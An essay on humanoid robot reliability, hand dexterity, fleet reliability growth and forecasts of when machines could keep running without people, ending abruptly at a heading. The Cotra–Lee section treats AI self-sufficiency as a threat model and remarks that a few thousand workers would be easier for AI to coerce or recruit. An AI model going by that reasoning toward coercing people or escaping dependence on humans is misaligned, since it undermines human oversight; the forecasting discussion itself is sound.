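*Robot Metabolism* (2024, published in a journal in 2025) describes the Truss Link, a motorised bar that can lengthen and shorten and that connects to other bars with magnets at its ends. Several links can form a tetrahedron that moves by changing the lengths of its edges. In one experiment, a tetrahedron dropped a dead link and replaced it with another it had come across. In another, a tetrahedron helped a flat arrangement of links fold into a second tetrahedron. Robots could also grow by adding spare links, and one could use its extra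 link like a walking stick to get down a slope faster.

The comparison with metabolism is partly fair. Like animals, these robots can take in material from their surroundings and build it into their bodies, using either loose links or links from other robots. But a person controlled the links from a keyboard in all the physical experiments, so the robots didn't detect the dead link or choose to replace it. They also depend on whoever makes the links, because they can only use finished Truss Links with the motor and battery already inside. A mouse can eat seeds because its cells break them down into small molecules and build mouse tissue from those.

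### Does a robot need to heal?

Many engineers would say that robots don't need any of this. If a spare knee is cheap and takes an hour to fit, there is little reason to wait months for a knee to mend itself. Suppose a robot works for an average time $T$ between breakdowns and each repair takes a time $R$. The share of the time that it is available for work is

$$\frac{T}{T + R}$$

A robot that breaks down every 100 hours and needs an hour's repair is available 99% of the time. A person who breaks a shin once every 20 years and is off work for four months is available about 98% of the time, counting only that injury. So a fragile robot with good service can match a tough animal that heals slowly. (The numbers for the robot are made up.)

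Hip replacements offer some support for this view. Surgeons replace worn hips, which the body can't heal, with joints made of metal, plastic or ceramic. More than half of these joints last 25 years, so a well-made part can evidently take decades of walking without repair. Ant colonies also rely on replacement.

Robots that recover by replacing broken parts need somebody to make the spares. Suppose a million robots have 30 joint motors each and a motor lasts five years. They will need six million new motors every year, along with the magnets, bearings, copper wire and chips that go into them. A robot that depends on replacement is only as resilient as its supply of parts. If a port closes or a factory burns down, the robots will start to fail one after another, even if technicians can swap a joint quickly.

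The ability to limp also matters more when a robot is far from repair. A robot in a warehouse can get a new leg the same day, but one on Mars may never get one and has to rely on limping. Turrisi and colleagues give planetary exploration as a reason for their work. Limping is useful even in a warehouse, because a damaged robot that can walk to the repair bench doesn't need anyone to fetch it.

Replacing parts is also a poor way to handle small damage. Bone cells repair tiny cracks that the animal never notices. A robot's joint keeps wearing until a sensor or technician detects the wear or the joint fails, and a crack in the main frame may mean replacing most of the robot.

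The two positions are closer than they look, because healing is a kind of replacement. A mended bone is largely new material that cells have made on the spot, and the 330 billion cells a body makes each day are easily made spare parts. Animals in effect have a factory that fits inside the body, copies itself and runs on food that is easy to find. Engineers have nothing like it, and faster searches for gaits or body shapes won't provide it. They may not need it as long as people run the factories that make robot parts. A population of robots that had to do without people would have to run the whole supply chain itself or find a much more compact way to make its parts.

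## Hands, wear and breakdowns in humanoid robots at work

How many spare parts a population of robots needs depends on how often the robots break down. Humanoids now work regular shifts in a few factories and warehouses. Their makers have published figures on hours and tasks, but very little on breakdowns. The hand is the part most likely to limit these robots.

### Why hands are so hard

A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom (separate directions in which its joints can bend) and about 17,000 touch sensors, and it usually works for decades. In *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, the AI writer Newman (2026) compared it with that year's robot hands, some of which have as many as 27 degrees of freedom. Some companies have also fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, more than the thousand or so in a human fingertip. But nobody has made sensors this small that withstand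 heavy use, and no robot hand comes close to the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A more favourable assessment in the newsletter *It Can Think*, which Newman links to, rates the best new hands as roughly human in dexterity and sensing, but not in strength or robustness.

Touch matters more to dexterity than one might expect. Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* describes a demonstration from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match, move every joint and feel the forces in her muscles.

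It is hard to fit strength, durability and sensitive touch into something as small as a hand. The muscles that bend a person's fingers most strongly are in the forearm and pull on tendons. A robot designer can put motors in the fingers, but small motors are weak for their weight. If the motors are in the forearm instead, their cables have to run through the wrist and wear as it bends. Touch sensors have to be near the surface, where objects rub against them. A thicker covering protects them but blurs the signal. Human skin can stay thin and sensitive because it replaces its outer layer about once a month.

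Extra parts also make a hand less durable, even if each part is good. Suppose a hand stops working when any one of its $n$ joints fails, and each joint fails at random after an average time of $\theta_{\text{joint}}$. Then

$$\theta_{\text{hand}} = \frac{\theta_{\text{joint}}}{n}$$

If a joint lasts 50,000 hours on average (a made-up figure), a gripper with one joint fails every 50,000 hours and a hand with 27 joints fails every 1,850. Adding 1,000 touch sensors that each last a million hours would cut this to about 650 hours if the hand needed all of them. A hand that could keep working with some dead sensors, as a human hand can, would last longer.

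Industry has mostly avoided the problem by using simpler hands. According to Brooks, the usual robot hand is still the parallel-jaw gripper, which dates from the mid-1960s and has two fingers that move together and apart. One German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are also common, and shippers have adopted softer packaging that the cups can grip more easily. Brooks, who has sold thousands of robots to factories, says nobody has made jointed fingers with enough force, robustness and working life for real industrial use.

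### What the companies report

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* gives an unusually detailed account of a humanoid at work. For about six months, Figure 02 robots worked ten-hour shifts, Monday to Friday, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. They picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them on a welding fixture to within 5 millimetres. In more than 1,250 hours, they loaded over 90,000 parts. One robot working those shifts would reach 1,250 hours in 25 weeks, so probably only one was working at a time. Figure doesn't say how many robots shared the job.

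Figure set three targets:

- The robot should complete each cycle, in which it loads three parts, within 84 seconds.
- It should place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles.
- Nobody should have to pause or reset it during a shift.

A ten-hour shift fits about 430 such cycles, so 99% accuracy would still allow about four bad loads per shift. At full pace, the robots would have loaded about 160,000 parts in 1,250 hours, well above the number Figure reports. Production line stoppages or slow or idle robots could explain the difference. Assembly Magazine notes that Figure did not share results for its targets.

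Figure reports "minimal hardware failures" and says the forearm failed most. The forearm has three degrees of freedom in a tight space that is hard to keep cool. It also held a circuit board that passed messages between the main computer and the wrist motors. For the next model, Figure 03, the engineers removed the board and the cables that flexed with the wrist, and connected each wrist motor's controller directly to the main computer.

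Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics, has worked much longer. It has logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer facilities, doing jobs such as sorting and feeding machines, according to The Robot Report. In 2025 Digit robots moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage bins) for the logistics company GXO, or about 400 per working day. A person moving one tote every 30 seconds could do a day's work in less than three and a half hours. Agility had $1.8 million in sales in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*).

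Batteries limit how long most of these machines can work. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* says most humanoids run for 2 to 4 hours on a charge, while a normal shift lasts 8 to 12 hours. The Robot Report credits Digit with a 16-hour operating time "based on a standard charge", which may include stops to recharge. Figure doesn't say how long its robots ran per charge at BMW.

Figure hasn't published the most useful numbers for judging durability, which are how many times its robots failed at BMW, how often people had to intervene and how many parts they replaced. Agility doesn't seem to have done so for Digit either. This may change, because Agility became a public company in November 2026. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the hype*, Black (2026) expects Agility's quarterly reports to include comments on mechanical problems.

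Agility has a financial reason to prevent breakdowns, because it pays for repairs. Dynamo, an investment firm, reports that customers pay $8,500 a month per robot, including maintenance. Black reports that Agility has $300 million of contracts to supply 1,000 of its next robots for three years, or $100,000 per robot per year. The materials for the previous model cost $125,000. Dynamo calculates that a robot has to work about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts a day, to cost no more than warehouse workers. That is about 20,000 hours over the five-year life that Agility assumes.

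### Shipments are growing faster than useful work

Counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. The research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists counts of 19,100 and 22,000 from two other firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. Counterpoint Research, which had counted 22,000 for the first half, counted more than 16,000 for the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). If fourth-quarter shipments match the third quarter's, Counterpoint's total for 2026 would be around 54,000.

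Most of the recent growth came from robots that deal with the public in parks, shops and other venues. Life.ru, a Russian news site that summarised a November 2026 report in *The Economist*, says that about 60% of humanoids are used for data collection, research and entertainment. It adds that everyday work requires parts that wear more slowly. Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million bends. A joint that bent every two seconds would reach that number after about 11,000 hours, a little over half of the 20,000 hours that Digit would need to work.

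### Can robots learn dexterity from demonstrations?

Better hands are of little use without software to control them. Many developers now use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. To train one, people typically operate a robot remotely and repeat a short task hundreds of times. Some companies also use videos of people working with their hands.

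Optimists think this will work for movement much as similar training worked for language. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in January 2026 that humanoids would match human ability that year. Agility's case is more modest. According to a statement to the US Senate Commerce Committee that appears to come from the company, a skilled engineer used to need many months to develop a new task for a robot, and modern AI can shorten this dramatically. If so, robots could become useful in many small businesses without matching a person at everything.

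The best evidence for the more ambitious view would be a robot that combines familiar skills to do an unfamiliar job. The startup Physical Intelligence reported signs of this in its model π0.7. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Humanoid Robot Hype Outpaces Lab Reality* (2026), a robot running the model nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, which the developers thought they hadn't trained it to do. They later found small amounts of relevant training data that may explain the result, which weakens the claim that the model combined skills by itself. It would still be good news for the optimists if so little data was enough.

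Jonathan Hurst of Agility says it is fundamentally flawed to think that more training data will solve the problem, and he expects it to take ten years for robots to do useful work in homes. His doubts carry some weight because his company sells humanoids. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks the methods that worked for language don't work for robotics, and said in January 2026 that no humanoid company knew how to make its robots smart enough to be useful. He estimates, according to Scientific American, that a four-year-old has seen 50 times as much data as the largest language models learned from. Taken alone, that estimate seems to describe a shortage that enough video could fix.

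Brooks's objection is harder to meet because it concerns the kind of data. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because people had already spent decades, or much longer for writing, working out how to record and transmit them. Nobody has done this for touch. Video of a hand lighting a match shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, or the faint vibration when the match starts to slip. Brooks also thinks that people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, whereas current training teaches robots to go straight from sensing to acting.

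This explains why robots can do some household tasks sooner than others. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who points out that folding a towel requires only a hand that opens and closes, precision of 1 to 3 centimetres and a camera to check the grip. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) therefore reports real progress with floppy materials, but towel folding is a weak test of Brooks's argument. Holson has proposed harder tests, such as hanging up a dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

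Newman warns that a company making a video of such tasks may show the one success in 100 attempts, arrange the scene to avoid difficulties or edit out delays. 1X's $20,000 home robot, Neo, still needs a remote operator for most tasks, according to Newsroom America.

Brooks concludes that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do people's manual work as well and more cheaply "any time within decades". He openly says that his own company makes warehouse robots on wheels, which gives him an interest in the matter. He also admits he was surprised that language models did so well without any experience of the physical world, so robots may learn more from video than he expects. People have also started to collect touch data. At MIT, researchers attached a robot hand with touch sensors to a glove, so that a person can move the robot's fingers while feeling some of the forces on its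 joints. Brooks seems right that video alone leaves out something important. That is a reason to record touch, but it doesn't show that doing so will take decades.

### Mean time between failures

A robot that learns to use its hands also has to keep working. If its failures happen at random at a steady rate, with a mean time between failures of $\theta$, the chance of getting through $t$ hours without one is

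$$P = e^{-t/\theta}$$

A robot with $\theta = 100$ hours gets through a ten-hour shift without a breakdown about 90% of the time, while one with $\theta = 10{,}000$ hours does so 99.9% of the time.

Even if the robots at BMW had worked all 1,250 hours without a failure, that record would rule out only values of $\theta$ below about 417 hours at the usual 95% confidence. With a true $\theta$ of 417 hours, the formula gives them a 5% chance of running that long without failing, because $e^{-1250/417} \approx 0.05$. To show in the same way that $\theta$ is at least 10,000 hours, a company would need 30,000 hours without a failure, which would take eight robots about a year at two shifts a day.

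### How reliability grows with use

In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared failure records for machines such as aircraft generators and a jet engine. He noticed that as engineers found and fixed faults, the mean time between failures rose as a power of the total hours that all the machines of a type had run:

$$\theta = \theta_0 \left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right)^{\alpha}$$

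Here $\theta_0$ is the mean time between failures after $T_0$ total hours, and $\theta$ is the value after $T$ hours. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how well the engineers turn failures into fixes, and it is zero if they fix nothing. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 are common. Progress slows because frequent faults show up first and the rest take longer to appear.

With $\alpha = 0.4$, ten times as many hours raise $\theta$ only 2.5 times. Turning the formula round gives the hours needed for a hundredfold gain:

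$$\frac{T}{T_0} = 100^{1/0.4} = 100^{2.5} = 100{,}000$$

To see what this could mean for humanoids, take the following assumptions:

- **Starting hours:** 65,000, Digit's published total.
- **Starting reliability:** one failure every 100 hours. This is made up, since Agility's figure isn't public.
- **Goal:** one failure every 10,000 hours, or two in a working life of 20,000 hours.
- **Use:** each robot works 4,000 hours a year, close to the 330 hours a month at which Digit would pay for itself.
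- **Learning:** the company learns from every failure and applies each fix to its whole fleet.

The fleet then needs $65{,}000 \times 100{,}000 = 6.5$ billion hours. (Humanity gets through that many hours of living in less than one hour, which gives some idea of how much more testing hands of flesh and bone have had.) The 1,000 robots that Agility has contracted to supply would need about 1,600 years. A larger fleet would be faster, but the answer depends heavily on the exponent:

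| Exponent $\alpha$ | Total hours must grow by | 10,000 robots | 50,000 robots | Fleet that starts at 10,000 and doubles every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4.6 million times | 7,500 years | 1,500 years | 13 years |
| 0.4 | 100,000 times | 160 years | 33 years | 7 years |
| 0.5 | 10,000 times | 16 years | 3 years | 4 years |
| 0.6 | 2,200 times | 4 years | 8 months | 2 years |

Agility's factory in Oregon could build 10,000 robots a year at full capacity, and all companies together will probably ship close to 50,000 in 2026. The industry total overstates how many robots' failures can help improve any single design, because a failure in an AgiBot wrist doesn't help Agility fix Digit unless the two companies share parts or data. Many of the robots shipped in 2026 also work in shops or laboratories, and greeting customers puts little wear on a hand.

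The fleet's growth rate matters more than its size today. At an exponent of 0.4, a fixed fleet of 10,000 takes 160 years, but one that starts at that size and doubles every year takes a little over seven. Global shipments more than doubled between 2025 and 2026, but the company would have to keep doubling its fleet until it had more than a million robots at work. That may be difficult, since few businesses will buy robots that break down every 100 hours. Companies could begin with jobs where breakdowns do little harm and use the hours worked there to improve the robots for harder jobs.

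### Redesigns that beat the curve

Duane's formula describes gradual improvement to a design, but a company can also replace the design. Suppose the forearm caused 40% of Figure 02's failures (Figure gives no percentage) and the new wrist electronics removed all of them. The mean time between failures would rise by a factor of $1/(1-0.4) = 1.67$. To get the same gain through gradual improvement at an exponent of 0.4, total hours would have to grow by a factor of 3.6.

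However, removing one weak point can't produce a hundredfold gain unless that point causes 99% of the failures. A new design can also bring new faults. Larger jumps usually require a different kind of machine. The last big piston engines on airliners needed an overhaul after a few thousand hours at most, while many modern jet engines run for 20,000 hours before they are taken off the wing. Much of that gain came from replacing the pistons with a mechanism whose main parts rotate.

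Robot makers can also make hands last longer by leaving out joints they don't need. In the earlier example, a one-joint gripper lasts 27 times as long as the 27-joint hand it replaces. Achieving the same improvement without removing joints would take nearly 4,000 times as many hours of experience. A company that only wants to move bins can use such a gripper today, but one that wants robots to repair other robots probably can't, because repairs involve cables, small screws and connectors in awkward places. Robots that can adapt to a dead joint could help there, since a fault matters less if it doesn't stop the work.

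### What this implies for "within decades"

If humanoid fleets stay near their present size and reliability improves at a typical rate, the example supports Brooks's view that decades won't be enough for a hundredfold gain. If one company's fleet keeps doubling, the same gain takes between about four and thirteen years at common exponents. Durability alone would therefore delay humanoids for many decades only if fleets stop growing, engineers learn unusually little from failures, or the robots start out much worse than one failure every 100 hours. Even if the robots began at one failure every 10 hours, a fleet that doubled every year would need only about eight more years at an exponent of 0.4.

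The calculation applies to machines that can already do the job. Millions of operating hours will make grippers more reliable, but they won't produce a fingertip that can feel a match slip. If the work requires that kind of touch, someone first has to build a hand that has it and survives normal use, and operating hours give no basis for predicting when that will happen.

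## How soon machines could maintain themselves

Robots that lost their human suppliers would have to make their own motors, gears and chips. No machines come close to passing Cotra's test of self-sufficiency, in which every human dies and the AI systems have to carry on alone. In a debate with Lee, Cotra guesses that keeping today's AI systems going takes the work of tens of millions of people.

Her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, lists what machines would have to do instead. They would need to keep the electricity on and repair both the power plants and the buildings that house the chips. For a while they could run more copies of themselves on the same hardware by making their software more efficient. After that they would need more hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power sources. Over longer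 periods, the machines would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

Even that list is incomplete. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, said it was hard to separate chips and energy from the rest of the economy. A chip factory needs gases, acids, pumps and spare parts for the pumps, and each of those has its own suppliers.

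### Copying faster than wearing out

None of this requires robots that last as long as people. Like an ant colony, a population of machines can survive if it replaces its members faster than it loses them. Imagine a set of machines that includes everything needed to make more of the same, from mines to robots. In a year it makes new equipment equal to a fraction $b$ of what already exists, and keeps a share $r$ of this for its own growth. If machines last $L$ years on average, about $1/L$ of them wear out each year, so

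$$\text{growth rate} = rb - \frac{1}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{doubling time} = \frac{\ln 2}{rb - 1/L}$$

With a made-up value of $b = 0.9$, the results are:

| Average life | Share kept for growth | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | All | 0.8 | 10 months |
| 5 years | All | 0.7 | 12 months |
| 5 years | Half | 0.25 | 33 months |
| 2 years | All | 0.4 | 21 months |
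| 1 year | All | −0.1 | Never: the population shrinks |

How long the machines last matters most near a threshold of about 13 months, below which the population dies out. Extending their lifespan from five years to ten shortens each doubling by only about two months.

Frequent breakdowns also slow growth, because robots can't make anything new while they are repairing each other. If repairs take half their working time, growth slows as much as it would if they gave away half their output.

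### Ten years or fifty

Cotra gives machines better-than-even odds of becoming self-sufficient within ten years and thinks five years is possible. Lee gives them less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10 to 20% chance of never becoming self-sufficient.

Lee is cautious partly because he misjudged an earlier robot. Six years before the debate, he went to see Starship's delivery robots, boxes on wheels that carry lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still uncommon. Lee doesn't think they needed any major breakthrough. He suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits held them back.

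Lee expects that, after the first humanoid with every human physical ability, it will take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable ones. That isn't especially slow, since humanoid makers would have built 100 million in total by about 2036 if output doubled every year from about 54,000 in 2026. So Lee's median of fifty years implies that he expects a long wait for the first fully capable robot, which is his main disagreement with Cotra.

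They also disagree about tacit knowledge, skills that workers have but nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers each know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

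Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this work while the workers are still there, because it is profitable, and that more capable AI could learn a new job from books and by trial and error. But companies will train AI only on jobs they have a reason to automate, and the incentive may be weak for an obscure supplier of valves. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill these gaps, much as language models learned to write code, essays and history answers from one broad course of training. Her forecast therefore depends heavily on robots that can learn many kinds of work.

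Collier suggested that the incentive to automate chip factories must be huge. Lee wasn't sure, because he assumes chip makers have already automated most routine tasks and employ people mainly to fix what goes wrong. Cotra replied that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply, so anything that helps it expand faster is valuable. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of most jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. If he's right, companies pursuing profit could build a highly automated economy that would still stop without people.

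Cotra also asked about an easier milestone, in which AI systems need only a thousand unskilled people, who wear cameras and follow instructions through earpieces. Lee thinks tens of millions is more realistic because the remaining jobs are scattered and need people on site, such as at a mine in Chile. The number also matters for safety because a few thousand people are much easier to coerce or recruit than tens of millions.

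Machines might not need humanoid bodies. Lee says cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. Cotra suggests that superintelligent AI might direct laboratory work that produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Something of the kind is clearly physically possible, since bacteria exist, but their existence is little help in estimating how long it would take to design one. Lee thinks it could take decades.

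Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how capable they become. Lee would look especially at their cost and ease of repair. Cotra wants a graph of progress in robot hands and a map of the AI supply chain showing how many people it still needs. They disagree about specialised machines. To Cotra, any robot that takes over part of the chain is progress, but Lee would take rapid progress without many humanoids as a sign that people remain essential. He said a rapid rise in humanoid numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots weren't amazing. Shipments rose fast in 2026, but many of the robots went to entertainment and research, so this is only weak evidence against him.

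### Could the economy double every year?

The research organisation Forethought published work in 2025 on an "industrial explosion", in which robots and factories build more robots and factories at an accelerating rate. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three phases. AI systems first direct human workers, then run machines that reproduce without human labour, and finally manufacture things with atomic precision. They discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. In the formula above, a weekly doubling requires a growth rate of about 36 per year, so the machines would have to make their own equivalent roughly every ten days. Bacteria reproduce much faster than that, but factories are far slower, so weekly doubling presumably depends on the third phase.

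Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, gives a more modest estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He used the US government's 2017 input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced human workers in the model with robots and chips, then calculated the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand by making its own inputs. Output doubled about every year, or in well under two years when he included construction delays.

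The economy doesn't grow like that now because extra factories would have no workers. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder's automated economy could reinvest nearly everything. If it reinvested only half, output would double every 20 months. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would hardly matter, since they are a small part of the total. Giving up fossil fuels would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

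Growth would start more slowly, because the robots and the machine tools to make them don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again.

The calculation assumes that AI can already do every kind of remote work, and that such an AI could also operate robots. Binder argues that hardware isn't holding robots back. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. These are good reasons to doubt that most jobs need a humanlike hand, but they don't show that affordable robots are durable enough.

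Binder cites Unitree's G1, a child-sized humanoid that sells for about $13,500, as evidence that robots will be cheap. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI (2026), reports that a G1 can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs 10 minutes to cool. Remote control can be used to test a robot's body separately from its AI. In 2025, researchers had people control a humanoid's whole body, and its motors still tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes.

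Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock. If it had to rest half the time, payback would take 12 weeks. If it also worked at a quarter to a tenth of human speed, as Physical Intelligence's robots did on most of a set of household tasks, payback would take one to two years, and the robot might not last that long. Better AI could make the robot faster, but someone would still have to redesign the motors.

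### Bottlenecks

A single scarce input can limit how fast robot production grows. If robots need precision gears and the supply of gears doubles only every three years, robot production can't keep doubling every year for long.

Gears are one part that could run short as robot production grows. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) found that cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast spin into slow, strong movement, are not. They estimate that a typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers. The world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Giving a robot dexterous hands could at least triple the number of reducers it needs.

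New factories also take at least 6 to 9 months in China and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière imagine that at the end of 2027 robots suddenly become able to do most manual work and demand surges. They think companies could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. If companies made 10 million a year and each robot lasted five years, the population would level off at 50 million. That may be enough robots to run an AI supply chain, if they have the necessary skills. The production estimates assume that human engineers and workers do the work, so they could be higher if robots helped to build robots.

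Binder's answer to bottlenecks is that people freed from other jobs could do whatever machines can't. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran out of workers. This argument holds on average, but as Lee's example of a Chilean mine shows, the freed workers may live in the wrong place or lack the right skills. It also doesn't show that machines could be self-sufficient, because they would then have to do every essential task.

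Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that accounts of very fast progress rarely specify which robotics problems superintelligent AI would have to solve. Newman gives some examples. A general-purpose robot must be able to plumb a bathroom or repair an engine, and change its plan when a bolt sticks. Machines that maintained themselves would do this sort of work constantly. The most impressive robot demonstrations of 2026 lasted minutes, and Physical Intelligence's latest model could remember what it had done for up to 15 minutes.

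### The record of earlier forecasts

In 2000 Moravec predicted in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* that "universal robots" as big as people, with minds like a lizard's, might appear by 2010 and do almost any simple chore. He repeated the date in 2008, in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, but raised the computing power the robots would need from 5,000 to 20,000 million instructions per second. They would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Mouse-like and monkey-like robots would follow, then human-level ones by 2040.

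Robots with lizard-like intelligence, predicted to do a range of household chores by 2010, did not arrive. Millions of homes had robot vacuum cleaners by then, but no robot could do all of those chores, and ordinary households still don't have one that can.

Moravec derived the dates from the same comparison with the retina that gave the estimate for an ant's brain. The human retina detects about 10 million edges and movements a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions for each, or a billion a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing circuits, so he estimated that it does the work of about $10^{14}$ instructions per second. Nvidia's Jetson Thor can do about five times as many 8-bit operations per second. An 8-bit operation is simpler than the instructions Moravec had in mind. Even so, robots seem to have acquired roughly the computing power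 he thought they needed, well before 2040, but they still can't do the chores.

He had allowed for this possibility, writing that if his assumption was wrong, some skills would elude robots even after they had enough computing power. He thought this would suggest that computers lack some fundamental ability, but a shortage of training data, good hands and touch sensors seems a more likely explanation. His claim that robots were developing ten million times as fast as animals has the same flaw, because it compares the growth of computer memory per decade with the growth of the largest nervous systems per hundred million years and doesn't measure what robots could do.

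Forecasters made a similar mistake with cars. In 1995 an experimental vehicle crossed the United States, driving itself more than 95% of the time. Twenty years later Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son wouldn't need a driving licence in four and a half years. By September 2026 the company that grew out of the project, Waymo, ran driverless taxis in 11 cities.

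Brooks has a better record. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions, which he reviews every year. In mid-2026 Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, scored two of the robotics predictions early:

| A robot that can | Prediction in 2018 | Status in 2026, according to Brooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry a parcel from a vehicle into a house | In use no earlier than 2028 | No plausible demonstration; he counts the prediction as correct |
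| Help elderly people with several physical tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No solid demonstration of even one task; he counts it as correct |
| Get around almost any US home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, affordable product no earlier than 2035 | No demonstration |
| Seem as intelligent and attentive as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

Most of these predictions say that something won't happen before a certain date, so they come true whenever progress is slow. He did worse when he predicted that something would arrive. He expected that by 2025 a conversational agent would keep track of long-term context, and now says he was too optimistic. He also scores his own predictions. Still, anyone who planned around his dates for robots would have done much better than someone who trusted Moravec's.

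Brooks (2026) predicts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also says that launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew faster than he had foreseen, by 38% a year for eight years. At that rate, which Brooks calls very high for such a complex technology, launches double only every 26 months. The humanoid robot industry has been doubling far faster, but from a tiny base.

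In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks explains why he expects slow progress. A new research idea typically takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Even software often takes 20 years or more to spread, hardware takes longer, and technologies that reshaped the economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so. When a reader suggested that AI might shorten these periods, Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. That's a fair warning, but humans did the research in all of his examples, and that may soon change.

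### What faster AI research changes

A later post in Planned Obsolescence divides automation into stages. At "adequacy", machines could make at least some progress in a field without people. At "parity", losing the machines would set the field back more than losing the people. At "supremacy", the field would speed up if the people left. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy, and might reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills from far less data. She thinks the remaining work would then mostly be installing AI in enough places and building enough robots.

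AI is already doing much of the work on the software side. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But a robot also has a body, and people or machines have to build and test it. Suppose it takes a year to redesign a robot's hand, with six months of thinking, two of manufacturing and four of wear tests. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the new total is

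$$\frac{6}{10} + 2 + 4 = 6.6 \text{ months}$$

The whole cycle is only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant thinking would just double its speed. Over ten years, engineers could make about 18 redesigns instead of 10, which would be very useful but far less than a tenfold acceleration.

AI should speed up learning a skill much more than testing for wear, because each attempt at a skill is short. *ENPIRE* (2026) describes a system from Nvidia researchers in which AI coding agents run experiments on real robot arms. The agents train a controller, try it on the robots, study the logs and research papers, and rewrite the code (Clark, *Import AI 463*, 2026). The system scores each attempt and resets the scene automatically. It reached 99% success at tasks such as putting pins in a box and cutting a zip tie. Groups of eight agents found good solutions sooner than smaller groups.

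The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and this got worse as the number of robots grew. So for short tasks like these, thinking was a bottleneck, and faster AI would help a lot. If an attempt took one minute and the thinking after it took nine, thinking ten times faster would cut the total from ten minutes to 1.9. But Clark points out that the method needs tasks that a machine can score and reset, and a flooded bathroom is harder to reset than a pin box.

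Robots are also learning new skills with less practice. In August 2026 the startup Generalist announced that its model could do a new task after one human demonstration. The evidence on harder manipulation is mixed. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence completed 10 of 15 tasks proposed by Benjie Holson, such as peeling an orange, but with a success rate of only 52%. Holson published a harder set in January 2026, including making a bed and hammering a nail. More than seven months later, Understanding AI had found no announced solutions.

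Finding faults caused by wear is harder to speed up. After thousands of steps, some of Agility's robots began to fall when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had slowly flexed until crouching disconnected a cable, and standing up pushed it back in. An AI might have diagnosed the fault in minutes, but the robots would still have had to take those steps first, unless a simulation was good enough for the AI to predict the fault. AI could also learn more from each breakdown, which would raise the exponent in the reliability calculation and save years of testing.

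### The range of current forecasts

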